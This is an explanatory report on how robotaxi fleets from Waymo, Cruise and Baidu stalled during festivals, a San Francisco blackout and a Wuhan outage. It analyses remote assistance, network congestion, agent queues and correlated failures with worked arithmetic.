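# Crowds, Protests and Disasters as a Test of Deployed Autonomous Systems

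## What changes when a crowd gathers or a city is in trouble

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board. Waymo, the American operator that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). By the company's own count, they do well on ordinary days. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers have in the same areas, over 127 million miles. A festival, protest, power cut or flood tests the cars differently because it changes many of the things they depend on, for every car in the district at once.

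San Francisco launched its Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 from the Golden Gate Bridge, in fog that hid almost the whole show, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) puts the crowd at more than 100,000. As people went home at roughly the same time, the bridge closure added to the traffic, many people lost phone service, and dozens of Waymo cars came to a standstill in the Presidio, the park at the foot of the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some stood there so long that crews had to tow them. Waymo's statement mentioned "several" vehicles.

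### The car and the people behind it

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) give the car's software a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, which it lines up with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals. The software classifies moving objects, for example as cars, cyclists or pedestrians, and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path clear of all of them, the steering and brakes follow it, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The map is right only while the street keeps its usual layout, and the software predicts movement well only when people move roughly as they did in its training data.

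When the software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request over the mobile network to remote human agents, who answer its question or suggest a path but do not steer the vehicle. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site with oddly placed cones. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, and the agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D model of the scene, rewinds the video if necessary, and replies. In harder cases the agent proposes a path. The software checks any advice against current sensor data and can reject it.

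The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, separate this job from that of a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time from somewhere else. Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving. Tesla told the Senate that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

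Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment, or one for every 43 cars. Agents work from a common pool rather than watching particular vehicles, and they usually deal with a request in seconds. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A more senior American team handles collisions, police and towing. If a car still cannot move, a roadside crew retrieves it by hand. Markey's office asked seven autonomous-vehicle companies how often their cars need help, and all seven declined to say.

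### Why a safe stop can do harm

Engineers build an automated driving system for a stated range of places, times, weather and road conditions, called its operational design domain. When the car leaves that range, or something important breaks, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how this stop can vary: a car with a minor sensor fault pulls on to a motorway's hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged lidar stops where it is.

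It is disputed whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as a "minimal risk condition". A proposal from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school (Stanford CIS, 2022) would split the term in two, because otherwise a system that always stops in its lane would always meet its own standard. The "attainable" condition is the best stop the system can manage. The "expected" condition is the stop a fully working system would manage, given the state of the vehicle and the road. If a blizzard makes the road impassable for everyone, stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer find an available shoulder, stopping in the lane is only the attainable condition, and the driving system has failed.

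A crowd can block every car on a street, as a blizzard does, or stop only the autonomous ones. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for the Fourth of July, an excuse that holds only if human drivers on the same street could not move either. Reporting rules so far hardly make this distinction. SAE, the engineering standards body, observed in *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend United Nations rules on automated driving, that the text does not require a report when a car brings itself to a stop in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place.

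The only purpose of California's definition is to reduce the risk of a crash, which is enough for one car on a quiet street. If a vehicle comes along every two minutes, a robotaxi that blocks the lane for ten minutes inconveniences five drivers, most of whom steer round it. On an evacuation route with a vehicle every four seconds and no room to pass, the same stop holds up 150 vehicles. At 7.5 metres each, they form a queue more than a kilometre long, which blocks side streets and traps the tow truck.

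Fifty such stops can do more than fifty times the harm of one. One blocked street is enough to close a route, and fifty cars scattered over a district may also close the detours that drivers would have taken around the first. In *When Stopping Fails* (2026), Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues used municipal and public records to show that cars which stopped as a precaution had obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Robotaxis can also block one another. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first in a line of them cannot determine how to proceed, "the rest turn into paperweights" (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

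### Four things that shift together

Smoke and fog scatter light, which weakens both cameras and lidar. In a crowd, the nearest bodies hide the ones behind them (occlusion), and people stand so close to the car that the planner may find no path with its normal clearance. Some failures happen even when the hazard is in plain view. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, told developers in July 2026 that driverless cars had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

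The network link also weakens, because a mobile mast has limited capacity and a crowd that is filming and phoning uses it up. A power cut may shut the mast down altogether. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over, and other companies described similar designs to Markey's office. As the office's report points out, the weakness is that the car must then get off the road without advice. In a packed street, it may not find a free kerb.

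Norms on the road also change. A police officer's raised hand overrides a green light, families walk down the middle of the road, and a closure may consist of two bins and a volunteer. Waymo lists a crossing guard directing traffic among the common scenarios its cars handle without human help. It is harder to follow an officer whose gestures contradict the signal while people stream past on both sides, and an improvised closure won't appear on a stored map until someone adds it.

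All of this raises the demand for human help, and the wait for that help can lengthen faster than the workload grows. In an invented example, 70 agents serve 1,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. If each car sends one request an hour, eight or nine agents are busy on average and hardly any car waits. On a bad night, suppose each car needs help again five minutes after its last answer. The agents can give 140 answers a minute, so a full round of the fleet takes about seven minutes, of which each car spends five driving and two waiting. If confusing scenes also make each answer take two minutes, the round takes almost 29 minutes and each car waits for nearly 24 of them. The wait is then eleven times as long, although each answer takes only four times as long.

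During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that when robotaxis block other robotaxis, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. The design in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) does have a fleet manager oversee all the vehicles while remote operators attend to single ones.

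### The arithmetic of joint conditions

Suppose that smoke, a failed network link and people walking in the road each occur in 1% of hours. If the three are independent, they coincide in one hour in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about one hour every 114 years, so a developer could reasonably decide not to test the combination.

Now suppose that festivals bring all three conditions and fill 0.2% of hours, or about 17 and a half hours a year. Each condition can still hold in exactly 1% of hours, so separate statistics on smoke, the network and pedestrians would look the same as before, but the three now coincide 2,000 times as often. If the conditions are independent outside festivals, the correlation coefficient for each pair is only about 0.2.

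The same thing happens with cars as with conditions. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 robotaxis, each with 730 stalls a year, an average of two a day. In fleet A the stalls are independent, with causes such as a flat tyre or a confusing delivery van. Its worst day in a typical year has about seven stalls, and a day with ten or more happens about once in 60 years. Fleet B has 630 independent stalls, plus 100 on one evening when a crowd fills the streets and the network fails. The fleets look equally reliable by annual average, but a tow company with ten trucks could handle almost any day in fleet A and would be overwhelmed that evening in fleet B.

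Fleet B has a correlated failure, meaning failures that tend to happen together, usually because they share a cause. If *n* cars each stall on a given day with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number stalled is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

For fleet A, ρ is zero. For fleet B it is about 0.014, too small to notice by comparing two cars, but the formula multiplies it by 999, making the variance more than 14 times fleet A's. Robotaxis have plenty of shared causes that could produce a correlation this small, since the cars in a fleet run the same software, rely on the same pool of agents and often stand in the same street. Human drivers in a jam differ from one another, and some will edge through a gap that others refuse.

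Wrongly assuming that cars will need help independently of one another does the most harm in staffing decisions. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) compares separate teams of supervisors for three adjacent counties with a single pooled team. Pooling helps when one county is busy while the others are quiet, but that advantage disappears in a regional disaster, when all three are busy at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support all driving in the United States if a car needs five minutes of help once in 397 hours. An emergency lockdown could produce 147,000 simultaneous requests, nearly eight for every operator.

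The absolute figures are not very reliable because the 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 disengagements in California. At that rate, 3,000 cars on the road would not keep even one agent busy, yet Waymo has 70 on duty, so either requests are now far more frequent or agents spend much of their time on other work. The mismatch between average and simultaneous demand does not depend on the exact rate. Waymo plans its staffing from requests by city and time of day, projected trips and mileage. This should work well for fleet A, but it works for fleet B only if someone also checks what is happening in the city that evening.

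### Rare in the data, printed in the calendar

A fireworks show takes up perhaps five of the 8,760 hours in a year, less than 0.06%, so a developer who ranks situations by how often they appear in the driving data will put it near the bottom. But the city announces the date, place and starting time, and anyone can guess that the crowd will leave when the show ends. A shortage of data is therefore no excuse for failing to foresee the crowd.

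Power cuts and earthquakes come without notice, but they are familiar kinds of event. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said of the December blackout, "California loses power all the time." She was rejecting the label "edge case", an engineer's term for a situation at the extreme of what a system encounters. Waymo uses the label for such moments, Small reports, while NHTSA rejects it for emergency scenes. Smith's description of the blackout conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable" seems better.

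Even when an event is foreseen, its details are hard to predict, such as which masts will fail or where the police will improvise a closure. However, Waymo told KQED that it had successfully supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. If so, a crowd alone is not enough to stop a fleet, perhaps because a stadium crowd with working phones and planned road closures changes only one or two of the four conditions.

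A stress test puts a system under severe but plausible conditions to find where it breaks, including which combinations of conditions stop a fleet. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. For an event with a known date, the drill can use that night's street plan, the planned closures and the number of agents who will be on shift.

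## Lost connections: Cruise in San Francisco in 2023 and Baidu in Wuhan in 2026

On the night of Friday 11 August 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped with their hazard lights on and blocked the street in North Beach, a San Francisco district of bars and restaurants. They belonged to Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. The day before, the California Public Utilities Commission had voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across the city at any hour, with no cap on the number of cars.

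The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reports "as many as 10" cars stopped on Grant Avenue. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports nearly a dozen on Vallejo Street. The two streets cross, so both articles probably describe the same jam. The cars drove off after about 15 minutes. Aaron Peskin, who represented the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, said an emergency vehicle could not have got past them.

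### Cruise's two explanations

Cruise first blamed "wireless connectivity issues". Outside Lands, a three-day music festival, was taking place in Golden Gate Park, about four miles from North Beach. A Cruise manager texted Peskin that the festival had affected the mobile network and so the ability of the company's remote-assistance agents to route the cars. San Francisco police told the Chronicle the same thing. Peskin also said that Cruise was considering a private mobile network for its cars in the city.

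Other driverless cars stalled much nearer the park, according to Oreskovic (2023) in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*. A police officer drove one Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close.

KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise gave a different sequence of events five days after the jam. The company said a pedestrian deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from an agent. More pedestrians came into contact with the car while it waited, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it.

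In its new account, Cruise described the network as one reason the cars stayed stopped, and no longer as the reason they had stopped. It said that "limited bandwidth issues" had slowed its agents' guidance to several cars. It also said that many of its riders that night were festival-goers, which put more of its cars into a congested area. Peskin replied that, however the cars got stuck, Cruise had admitted that its agents could not communicate with them in time.

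Interference explains the shape of the jam well. If one car blocks a narrow street, the cars behind it stop too, and they all leave together once it moves. A network failure alone would more likely have left stopped cars scattered across the affected area. It also should not have stopped them for long, since Cruise told KTVU that a car with network trouble tries to pull off the road and can still drive without an agent's support.

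The 15-minute delay is harder to explain by interference. Waymo's agents usually deal with a request in seconds, and if Cruise's were about as fast, something else must have held up the lead car. The connection may have been slow, or people may have kept bothering the car for the full 15 minutes, in which case the connection hardly mattered. Telling these apart would require knowing when the lead car sent its request, when an agent's answer reached it, and when the last pedestrian stepped away. Cruise's reported statements include none of these times. Both of its explanations also place the origin of the trouble outside the company, first with the mobile carriers and then with a passer-by, which is another reason to check them against the logs.

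### How a crowd fills a mobile network

A mobile network divides a city into cells, each served by a base station with its own antennas, and all the phones and cars in a cell share its capacity. Many times a second, software at the base station selects which devices can send or receive and on which frequencies. If a cell can receive 20 megabits a second from its users and a phone streaming live video sends two, ten people in a festival crowd of thousands can fill the cell by streaming at once.

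Mobile networks usually reserve more capacity for downloads than for uploads, because most people download more. A crowd sharing video of itself uploads more than it downloads. So does a robotaxi that needs help, because it sends live camera views to a remote agent and receives very little data in reply, such as which lane to take. The car and the crowd therefore compete for the cell's limited upload capacity.

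Delay sets in well before the link fails. In the simplest queueing model, if a piece of data takes time *s* to send over an empty link, and the link is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average time to get through is

$$T = \frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

At half load this time is twice that of an empty link, at 90% it is ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% takes only 10% more traffic, so a tolerable link can become useless within minutes. An agent would first see the picture lose detail, then freeze. Cruise's complaint of "delayed connectivity", which Oreskovic quotes, would fit this stage.

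If the delay grows long enough, timers in the car or on the operator's servers run out and the session drops. The car then has to reconnect, and so do many of the phones around it. Devices trying to join a cell send their first messages over a small shared channel. When two transmit at the same moment, their messages can collide, forcing both to try again. A car can therefore fail to get through even when it has little data to send.

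A carrier can give some customers priority, so that the base station serves their traffic first, as American carriers do for emergency services. A robotaxi company could buy something similar. This would help when a cell is full but not when its mast has lost power, and it works less well the more priority users there are. In the hypothetical cell above, 50 stalled robotaxis each sending two megabits of video per second would need five times the cell's total capacity, even if no one in the crowd used a phone.

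Cars can also carry SIM cards for several carriers and switch to whichever is working. This protects well against a fault at one carrier but helps much less at a festival, because the crowd includes customers of every carrier and fills all their cells at the same time, and rival carriers often put antennas on the same tower. A private network of the kind Peskin described would have kept Cruise's data separate from the public's traffic, but Cruise would have needed radio spectrum and antennas throughout its service area.

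### Could a festival four miles away do it?

Phone congestion in Golden Gate Park probably did not directly disconnect cars in North Beach. In a dense city, a cell typically reaches from a few hundred metres to a kilometre or two, so phones in the park connect to different masts from a car in North Beach. The cells do share fibre lines and central equipment, and an overload there could reach both districts. But it would also have affected a great many ordinary phone users between them, not just one taxi company.

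The festival could more plausibly have caused the jam in two ways. People leaving the park may have taken Cruise cars to North Beach, where the bars would have been busy on a Friday night anyway, and the combined crowd may have overloaded the local cell network. Or the festival may have kept Cruise's remote agents busy. Cruise said that heavy congestion had led it to provide remote assistance, and if its agents were busy with cars near the park, a request from North Beach would have had to wait even with a good signal. A bystander could not have told that delay from a slow network. The shortage of agents is only a conjecture, though, because Cruise itself spoke of a "data lag".

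The fact that the police agreed adds little, since they do not run the network and the Chronicle does not say what they based their statement on. A carrier's figures for the load on the North Beach cells that night would be far better evidence. On the available evidence, congestion is a plausible cause of the trouble close to the park, where Cruise said that slow data and enormous crowds together forced its field crews to move several cars. It is a weak explanation for the trouble in North Beach, unless the crowd there caused the congestion.

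### Wuhan: a hundred cars and no crowd

At 8.57 pm on Tuesday 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police said early the next day that they suspected a "system failure", that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt.

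Most reports repeat a figure of at least 100 cars, which was not in the police statement. A traffic officer gave it in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later commentary on the Phoenix news portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

Some cars had stopped on elevated roads. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The whole journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours. Other local media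 reported passengers stuck in their cars for nearly two hours. Online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

Passengers reported different results from the emergency button. One told Red Star News that an agent answered within seconds, blamed the stop on a network fault and let the passenger get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, but each call cut off, and the passenger needed more than 20 calls to the ordinary customer line to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

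The successful call is some evidence that the fault lay in Baidu's servers or in software that depended on them. The car could not drive but could still carry a phone conversation, so the mobile signal around it was probably working. The evidence is not conclusive, because the emergency line may use a separate connection.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, made a similar guess from the number of cars, telling Wang that a breakdown between the vehicles and the company's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. In TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), industry analysts suggested that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms had set off a "safe stop".

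By July, the guess was being reported as fact. The 凤凰网 commentary states, without naming a source, that the cars lost their link to the cloud and that this made them stop in place. In August, the same portal's news report called the event a cloud system fault. FintecDaily also calls it that, in the same sentence that notes that Baidu has not disclosed the cause.

No official finding has established the cause. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the results of an investigation would become public, but by September Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed. In late November, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), still described the event only as an abnormal stoppage of multiple vehicles. The official description remains "system failure", a preliminary term that would apply equally well to a broken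 link, a crashed server or a bad software update.

Even the state of the service is unclear. Apollo Go suspended rides throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and China paused new permits nationwide a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In August, users described taking rides in outlying districts again. But around the time of Baidu's results in mid-November, local authorities were telling residents that the cars were on road tests in one zone to prepare for a staged return of the commercial pilot.

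The cause of the Wuhan failure is unexplained, but the reports mention no festival, storm or power cut that evening. The sensors had an ordinary view and people were behaving normally, yet a hundred cars stopped within the same evening. An operator watching only the events calendar would have had no warning. Fleet B's bad evening in the earlier arithmetic began with a crowd, but the failure of any component the cars share can cause the same correlated failure.

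### Continue, pull over or stop

A robotaxi that loses its link still has its sensors, map and driving software on board, so it can in principle carry on, look for a place to pull over, or stop where it is. The best choice depends on the road, how long the link stays down and how soon the car is likely to need human help.

Carrying on is clearly right for a gap of a few seconds, such as a short tunnel. For longer gaps the danger is that the car meets something it cannot resolve and has nobody to ask. Suppose that cars on a quiet evening need help once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance that a car can drive for ten minutes without needing any is

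$$e^{-10/60} \approx 0.85.$$

If 100 cars lose their connection and keep driving for ten minutes, about 15 would get stuck, compared with all 100 if they stop at once. Most of the other 85 or so would have time to find a quiet side street, and many would finish their trips.

If each car in a crowd needs help every five minutes on average, as on the bad night imagined earlier, the chance of getting through ten minutes without needing help falls to about 0.14. About 86 of the 100 cars then get stuck even if they carry on, some of them after driving deeper into the crowd. A rule to carry on would therefore have been a good one in Wuhan, if the lost connection was indeed the problem, but it would be a poor one outside a festival gate.

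Pulling over is the usual compromise where there is room, and Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have done it. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency line responded. In that case, at least, it seems that there was room to pull over and that the car was able to do it. It may have been waiting for an instruction that its own software could have issued.

Stopping in the lane is the simplest response to program, and its risk depends heavily on the speed of traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and about 75 metres from 80. The driver may not have that much room if a van in front hides the stationary car until it swerves at the last moment. On an elevated road, a passenger who gets out of the car is also in danger.

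The Wuhan stops may still have been justified. An industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably run into something unexpected and triggered a safety self-check, which would make the stop a deliberate protective measure. Stopping at once might have been the best option left if, for instance, the fault had corrupted the cars' own driving software, but it is much harder to defend if they had only lost contact with a server. The lack of an official finding on the cause therefore matters to other operators as well as to Baidu.

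China's regulators have since addressed lost connections in a compulsory national standard for automated driving. Under the draft, which a committee finished in June, a car may receive remote assistance but must not depend on it to drive (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). When communication is unstable or the assistance fails, the car's own system must choose a reasonable response, such as a minimal-risk stop. The authorities issued the standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the industry ministry's summary, published in 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the final version covers when a car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out.

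The draft wording leaves open the old dispute over what counts as a minimal risk condition. A car that stops in a live lane as soon as it loses its server connection has also acted without remote help. To rule out a repeat of Wuhan, inspectors would have to treat that stop as unreasonable wherever the car could have driven on or pulled over. They would also have to consider that a hundred cars may stop at once on a ring road, and not only how one car behaves on a test track.

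## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, or 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some of them in the middle, with their hazard lights blinking. This stoppage is much more fully documented than the one in Wuhan, because California's utilities regulator questioned Waymo in a formal proceeding and the city filed a reply.

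At a conference before the regulator on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed a timeline and the number of stops, but not how many different cars had stalled.

### From noon to midnight

According to Waymo's filing (Waymo, 2026), the first traffic lights lost power and went dark at about noon. Waymo began calling cars back to their depots at about 3 pm, but only because some of its own sites had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for remote assistance rose well above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 pm and hurried to park the cars or bring them in. It announced the suspension a little after 7 pm, Mission Local (2025) reports, and resumed service the next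 day except where the power was still off.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but the city's records show that the cars caused some trouble for emergency crews. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in. From about 3 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers were calling Waymo's emergency services hotline.

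SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one vehicle. In seven, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true numbers were higher, because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

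The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Some of that lag may be because people waited before complaining about a stationary car. But suspending rides also doesn't clear the cars from the streets, and a car returning to its depot must cross the same dark junctions as a car with a passenger. Waymo says it told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves, which should have spread out the crossings. If Waymo had given that order at 3 pm, it would have come two hours before the backlog began.

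### What the numbers count

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power, and Waymo logged 1,593 stoppage events there. The California Public Utilities Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people retrieved the car.

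The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted the 1,593 stops as separate cars, writing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". KQED's news report *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) made the same mistake. Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios. The stops average just under two for each of the 829 vehicles, but one car could stall many times, so the number of different cars that stopped may have been much lower than 829.

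Waymo also objects to treating all 1,593 stops as failures at dark signals. It says some cars stopped because of congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead, and that nobody can be certain a car needed its agent's help unless an expert reviews that stop. Waymo concludes that the total does not indicate its effect on traffic. That is fair for a car in a jam that would have existed anyway, but a car at the head of a queue blocks the lane whatever its reason for stopping. The city cannot determine which case was more common because it lacks the place and length of each stop, which Waymo claims are confidential. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours.

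Waymo says its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but it has not published how long the crossings took. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed could count as both a success and a stoppage event.

Sources nearly agree on how many Waymo cars had to be retrieved. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved about 62 and that first responders moved two more. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63, and SFMTA inferred "as many as 64" from Waymo's percentage. Waymo says some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, compared with the two cars Waymo reported.

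The California Assembly Transportation Committee's briefing for state legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), states that the Waymo vehicles "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot", which cannot be true of the cars that had to be towed. The briefing also says that the California Department of Motor Vehicles knew of such incidents only from social media and the news.

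The department has since required companies to report each vehicle immobilization, which it defines as a driverless stop in an active lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, on the scene or remotely. By that definition, there were at most 60-odd cases during the blackout. The utilities commission's definition gives 1,593, about 25 times as many, so a company could truthfully quote either number for the same evening.

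### Why the cars asked for help

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. But sometimes a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

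The caution makes sense when dark signals are rare. If, for example, one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the car mistakes a working signal for a dark one equally often because of low sun or a lorry in the way, then half of the signals that look dark to the car are working. A car that treats a red light as a four-way stop may drive out in front of fast traffic that has a green light, so a human check is worth a few seconds' delay.

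If a blackout darkened 80% of the district's signals, the same rate of mistakes would mean that only about one in 40,000 signals that appeared dark was working. The check would then prevent hardly any errors but take just as much of an agent's time. The car lacked the information that it was in a blackout, which Waymo's staff could have worked out from a cluster of requests in one part of the city.

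Waiting for confirmation also meant that agents had to answer more of the requests. On ordinary days, Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. If they normally resolve nine in ten this way, making every car wait for an agent multiplies the agents' work by ten, even if the number of requests stays the same. The waiting cars also added to the congestion, which gave the cars behind them new reasons to request help.

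### Seventy agents and a queue

Waymo has not published the number of requests that evening, the number of agents on duty or the length of the waits, so any model of the queue is only an illustration. The nearest staffing figure is from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. As in the earlier example, 70 agents could clear 140 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds, but only 35 if each took two minutes.

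When λ requests arrive per minute and each occupies an agent for *s* minutes, the average number of agents needed is

$$a = \lambda s.$$

A backlog grows as long as *a* exceeds the number of agents available. The 7,000 crossings over the 11 hours from noon averaged about 11 a minute. The first two rows of this table show that this average rate is too low to explain the backlog, even if every crossing had needed an answer.

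| Illustrative assumption | Requests per minute | Time per request | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 crossings spread over 11 hours | 11 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| 7,000 crossings spread over 11 hours | 11 | 2 minutes | 21 |
| Half the crossings in one hour | 58 | 30 seconds | 29 |
| All the crossings in one hour | 117 | 30 seconds | 58 |
| Half the crossings in one hour | 58 | 2 minutes | 117 |
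| Half the crossings in one hour, two requests for each | 117 | 1 minute | 117 |

A late peak in requests is an obvious possible explanation for the backlog, since Waymo dates the surge to about 5 pm, a few minutes after sunset. According to Axios, a driver who testified to the regulator had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo. Nightfall, rain and unlit streets could each have made the cars less certain about a junction, though Waymo does not mention any of them. But a peak alone would not explain the backlog, because 70 agents could have handled all 7,000 crossings in a single hour if each crossing needed one 30-second request.

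Longer handling times make a bigger difference. An agent may have to watch a junction for some time before advising the car if the traffic lights are out, a police officer is waving and drivers are going out of turn. If half the crossings happen in one hour, 70 agents fall behind once the average request takes more than 72 seconds.

Cars may also have sent more than one request per crossing, because the gap in traffic could close before an answer arrived. If each answer comes too late with probability *q*, a crossing needs 1/(1 − *q*) requests on average, which is two when half the answers are late and five when four in five are. A backlog lengthens the wait for each answer, which makes late answers more likely, and the repeat requests then add to the backlog.

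The 70 agents may not all have been free. They served every Waymo city, and it was also Saturday evening in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also passes each request only to an agent with the right certification. If only 35 agents were free and qualified, they would fall behind once requests took longer than 36 seconds each, instead of 72.

Together, these conditions can cause a backlog even if none of them is extreme. If half the crossings came in one hour, 35 agents were available and each request took 45 seconds, the company would need 44 agents, nine more than it had. Any one of those changes alone would have caused no backlog. The late peak would need 29 of the 70 agents, the slower answers would need eight, and if only 35 agents were available, the average load would occupy five of them. A company that tested its staffing against each problem separately would therefore have missed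 the shortage.

The size of the fleet limits the queue to 829 requests, provided that a waiting car sends no second request until it has an answer. With 70 agents available, the last car in a queue that long would wait about six minutes if each request took 30 seconds, and about 24 minutes if each took two minutes. The worst delays of the evening were longer, so a queue for remote advice probably does not account for them unless far fewer than 70 agents were available.

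### The telephone and the tow truck

At 5.14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 to have the car moved, and again at 5.55 to ask when the company's field team would arrive. The ambulance got there 40 minutes late.

Grant Avenue was fully blocked, which delayed an emergency unit on its way to join the first crew at a fire. The city had messaged autonomous-vehicle companies at 5.32 and 5.37, telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5.43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

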